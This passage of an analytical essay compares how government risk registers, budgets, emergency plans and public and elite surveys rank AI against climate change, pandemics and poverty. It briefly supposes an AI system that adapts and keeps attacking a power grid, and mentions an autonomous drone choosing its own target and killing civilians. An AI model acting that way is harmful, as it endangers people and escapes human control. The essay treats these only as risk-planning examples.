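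The method is only part of the explanation, because officials choose it. Jarvis had received the question about loss of control five months before the new edition came out. Economic motives may have made it easier to leave the method unchanged. A fairer test would be whether officials write an entry for a serious AI incident if one occurs.

### Budgets and emergency plans

Spending doesn't follow the rankings closely. The UK's 2023 biological security strategy came with about £1.5 billion a year. England's flood defences received nearly as much, about £1.3 billion a year from 2024 to 2026, although flooding scores lower than a pandemic on both likelihood and impact. Floods happen most winters, which makes the need easy to see. The AI Security Institute, the UK body that tests advanced models, had about £66 million a year in 2025, less than a twentieth of the biosecurity figure.

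These sums cover different things, and the AI figure leaves out other departments. It also predates the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which announced new measures in October. Still, the institute exists even though AI has no score, so a government can fund work on a risk without ranking it. A finance ministry can't learn from a ranking how much risk the next £1 million would remove, which is what a cost-benefit analysis is meant to estimate.

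The gap is wider in emergency planning. For nuclear war, Willis and colleagues list shelters and food stockpiles. For AI, they list ways to prevent a disaster, including a pause in development, but nothing that would make one less severe. They mark response and recovery "not applicable" because nobody knows what form the disaster would take. They also recommend planning where the evidence is adequate, which in practice puts AI behind better-understood hazards.

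General preparations would cover part of this gap. The UK keeps stockpiles and response teams for any emergency, and the US Act tells planners to assume that several levels of critical infrastructure have failed, possibly including power, water, transport and communications. Hospitals need backup generators whether a storm or an AI-assisted hacker cuts the power. But an AI system that adapted and kept attacking while engineers tried to restore the grid would require a different plan from a storm, and somebody has to write that plan before the emergency. In a 2026 letter on the website of the Senate Democrats, Senator Chuck Schumer asked the Department of Homeland Security for a plan to coordinate the response to AI-enabled hacking, which suggests that he hadn't seen one.

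## What surveys of the public and of leaders show

Pollsters ask people how worried they are about each of several threats, including AI. In several such surveys published in 2026, concern about AI had risen quickly but was usually still lower than concern about climate change.

The largest survey is AXA's *Future Risks Report 2026*, for which the polling company Ipsos asked 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries to rank 20 risks by their potential impact on society. Climate change came first in every age group. The combined risk "AI and big data" rose from seventh to second. A separate panel of 4,345 experts in 62 countries put AI first, up from fourth a year earlier, and climate change second.

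Most of those experts probably don't specialise in either subject. Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025) reports that 82% of the previous year's panel worked at AXA, an insurance company, and the rest came from its professional networks, mainly in finance. If the 2026 panel was similar, the result mostly shows that insurance staff have become more worried about AI. The list of risks also shrank from 25 to 20 between the two editions, which could explain a little of AI's rise.

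The United Nations surveyed 1,300 "stakeholders" in 155 countries for its 2026 Global Risk Report. They considered inaction on climate change the most important of 28 risks, but their concern about AI and other new technologies rose sharply, including about these technologies concentrating power.

AI has overtaken climate change in Chapman University's yearly survey of Americans' fears. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI "harming the political process" came third, behind corrupt government officials and another world war.

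The table adds the ratings behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), which cover two time horizons.

| Who answered | AI's rank | Climate change's rank |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 members of the public, 19 countries | 2nd of 20 | 1st |
| 4,345 experts, mostly insurance staff if the panel resembled 2025's | 1st of 20 | 2nd |
| 1,300 stakeholders, 155 countries | Not first, but rising sharply | 1st of 28 |
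| US public | 3rd (harm to politics) and 7th (harm to the economy) | In the top 25, below both |
| Over 1,300 leaders and specialists, next two years | 30th of 33 | 4th (extreme weather) |
| The same people, next ten years | 5th of 33 | 1st (extreme weather) |

### How the question changes the answer

People express the most concern about AI when a pollster mentions it by name. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. In an AP-NORC poll the following week, 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

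Gallup asks an open-ended question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Through 2025, hardly anyone answered with AI. Wiblin also noted in a November 2026 article that few people treated AI as a top concern.

These results are compatible. Suppose 100 voters all worry most about prices and second most about AI. All 100 would say yes if asked whether they are concerned about AI, but none would name it if asked for the most important problem. The first question shows how many people would welcome action on AI, while the second is a better guide to how many might change their vote over it.

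Adding more questions about AI can also move it up a list. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) lists only one fear under "Artificial Intelligence", that it will replace people in the workforce. In 2025, 49.2% of Americans were afraid or very afraid of that, compared with 41.5% for climate change affecting where they live and 52.3% for biological warfare. Chapman's 2026 survey asked about harm from AI to politics, the economy, the environment, jobs and personal relationships. Job replacement ranked just behind climate change that year, and AI entered the top ten because of the fears about politics and the economy.

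The AI fears that Marketplace describes from Chapman's survey don't include extinction. Quinnipiac's respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. So a donor who funds research on loss of control can't assume that everyone who fears AI shares that priority.

Polls are less informative about how likely the public thinks each cause is to lead to human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people's estimates changed when it changed the format of its question. Asking people to choose between causes avoids this problem. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 for the most likely cause of human extinction, far more chose nuclear war than AI.

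That answer may be out of date, at least for part of the population. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar divide in a poll of 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

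Attitudes differ even more between countries. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI's growing use in daily life. About half of Americans and half of Brazilians were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. A worldwide agreement on AI would need support in countries where the public is far less worried than in the US.

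### The World Economic Forum's ranking

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, surveys people in its own network. They come from universities, companies, governments, international organisations and civil society. The Forum collected their answers between 12 August and 22 September 2025.

Respondents ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th among risks over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. MHL News' *Global Risks in 2026* (2026) notes that no other risk rose as much between the two lists. Trade conflict and other economic confrontation between countries came first in the two-year list, followed by misinformation and social polarisation. Environmental risks took the first three places in the ten-year list.

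The World Economic Forum suggests that AI may rank low in the short term because respondents think its dangers are still some way off, or because they count those dangers under other headings, such as misinformation and armed conflict. In the second case, AI's rank would understate how much they worry about it.

The ranks also depend on how the organisers divide up a subject. Four risks ranked above AI in the ten-year list, and three of them were extreme weather, biodiversity loss, and critical change to the Earth's systems. If the survey had combined those three into one environmental risk that still came first, AI would have ranked third without anyone changing their opinion of it.

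Respondents to the survey rate the severity of each risk from 1 to 7. Someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone could reasonably give it a 7, because nothing could be worse, or a 1, because it probably won't happen, so the average rating can't be converted into a probability. AI's fifth place also doesn't mean that it is almost as dangerous as the risk in fourth. If the 33 averages were spread evenly across two points of the scale, neighbouring risks would be about 0.06 points apart, and a change of 0.6 would move a risk about ten places.

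The answers are also more than a year old, so they predate the warnings from AI company staff in autumn 2026. They still show how leaders think about timing. A minister who shares the two-year view has little reason to act on AI before the next election. But if a government needs five years to build up a regulator or negotiate a treaty, it would be too late if it waited until AI topped the short-term list.

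### Whether worry about AI crowds out other worries

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK. They randomly assigned participants to read headlines about catastrophic danger from AI, present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or AI's benefits. Participants then said how much various risks from AI concerned them.

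The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Present harms remained the greater concern throughout. Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich press release that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and argues that people should generally assume claims that one worry about AI distracts from another are false.

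The experiments are good evidence against the specific claim they tested. They are much weaker evidence about climate change or poverty, because they compared only worries about AI. Reading a few headlines is also different from following months of news coverage. And people can report worrying about everything on a questionnaire, but newspapers have limited space, parliaments have limited time, and donors have limited money. A closer test of these trade-offs would show people news about the risk of human extinction from AI and then ask them to divide $100 between AI safety, clean energy and malaria nets.

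In autumn 2026 many writers thought AI was displacing climate change. Wakefield (2026) had written in July, in *Frontier Panic*, that AI had replaced it as the main perceived threat to the planet. In October, The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026) said AI had "raced to the forefront of the global conversation". Prideaux (2026), in *THE CATASTROPHE WE PREFER TO IMAGINE*, recalls people at a community gathering huddling around a phone to read that AI had a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. Floods in Nepal had already faded from the headlines by then.

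Some people in climate finance had the same complaint. *Hold my (warm) beer* (McKibben, 2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that Aniket Shah, an executive at the bank Jefferies, asked the finance industry not to let AI overshadow talks on cutting emissions. Shah said that growth in demand from data centres was "not in the top five" causes of the problem. But climate change still drew attention, and organisers expected more than 100,000 people at New York's climate week.

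*AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (The Spectator, September 2026) made the opposite complaint. A Russian drone had chosen its own target at a Ukrainian petrol station and killed three civilians. By the writer's admittedly unscientific count, the attack got a few paragraphs in a few outlets, on a weekend when the media ran 156 articles about hosepipe bans. Such examples won't settle which issue gets too much attention, because each side can find them.

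The surveys don't support the strongest version of the claim, that AI has displaced climate change as the public's main concern, since climate change still came first among the public in AXA's 19 countries. They can't rule out a weaker version, that AI has reduced concern about climate change without overtaking it. When AI rises from seventh to second, other risks have to move down the ranking even if nobody has become less worried about them. To show displacement, a survey would need to find that concern about climate change had fallen because of AI. The United Nations found that its respondents considered environmental risks as a group slightly less important than before. But fear of war also grew, with 36% expecting a large-scale war within a year, and that could equally explain the decline.

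There is even less survey evidence about poverty. AXA asks about emerging risks, so malaria, which has killed people for thousands of years, is unlikely to rank near the top. Funding changes don't suggest that concern about AI is simply drawing money away from poverty, since expected AI wealth probably helped persuade Coefficient Giving to give more to global health. Government aid fell in 2025, but there is no sign that concern about AI caused the cuts.

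Some climate campaigners have decided to work on AI risk as well. nuclear-news' *Will it be AI or the climate crisis that ends humanity?* (2026) reproduces the opening of a Guardian article by climate activists and funders who present AI as a further danger alongside extreme heat and floods. They cite Kokotajlo's testimony to the US Senate, which gave a roughly 50% chance that AI companies would automate their own work by the end of 2028. Their support could help AI policy without hurting climate policy if they have time and money to spare.

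### What public rankings can settle

The Chapman list of fears works better as a guide to what voters care about than as a priority list for anyone who wants to improve the world, which is how David Brancaccio suggested treating it when he reported the results for Marketplace. Voters are entitled to want their government to tackle corruption before AI, just as they may want it to help the people it has harmed before preventing larger harms elsewhere. Cost-effectiveness models can estimate how many lives would be lost through that choice, but they can't show that it is illegitimate.

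Even so, people can fear something without wanting the government to deal with it first. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies, but respondents give up nothing by supporting a standard in a poll. Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026) found that only 9% of the experts who ranked AI among their top risks thought public authorities were well prepared for it, and in Europe only 3% did. AXA's figure for climate change was also low, at 13%. These answers show dissatisfaction with governments on both issues, but not where people would spend the next £1 billion. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had to divide a fixed sum between risks, and pollsters could ask the public to do the same.

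Public opinion also affects what governments can achieve. With 86% support for safety standards, a politician who votes for them runs little risk of angering the public. But if few people would change their vote over AI, a politician may also lose little support by opposing the standards, especially if companies lobby against them. The growing gap between liberals and conservatives should concern campaigners, because a law that only one party supports may not survive the next election. A donor choosing between AI policy and climate policy can use such polls to estimate each campaign's chance of success.

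Polls are a poor guide to how large a risk is. In the United Nations survey, new pandemics and other biological risks fell more in perceived importance than any other risk. Six years after Covid-19 began, people are thinking about pandemics less, but this doesn't make another one less likely. It may make one more likely if governments respond by cutting preparedness funding.
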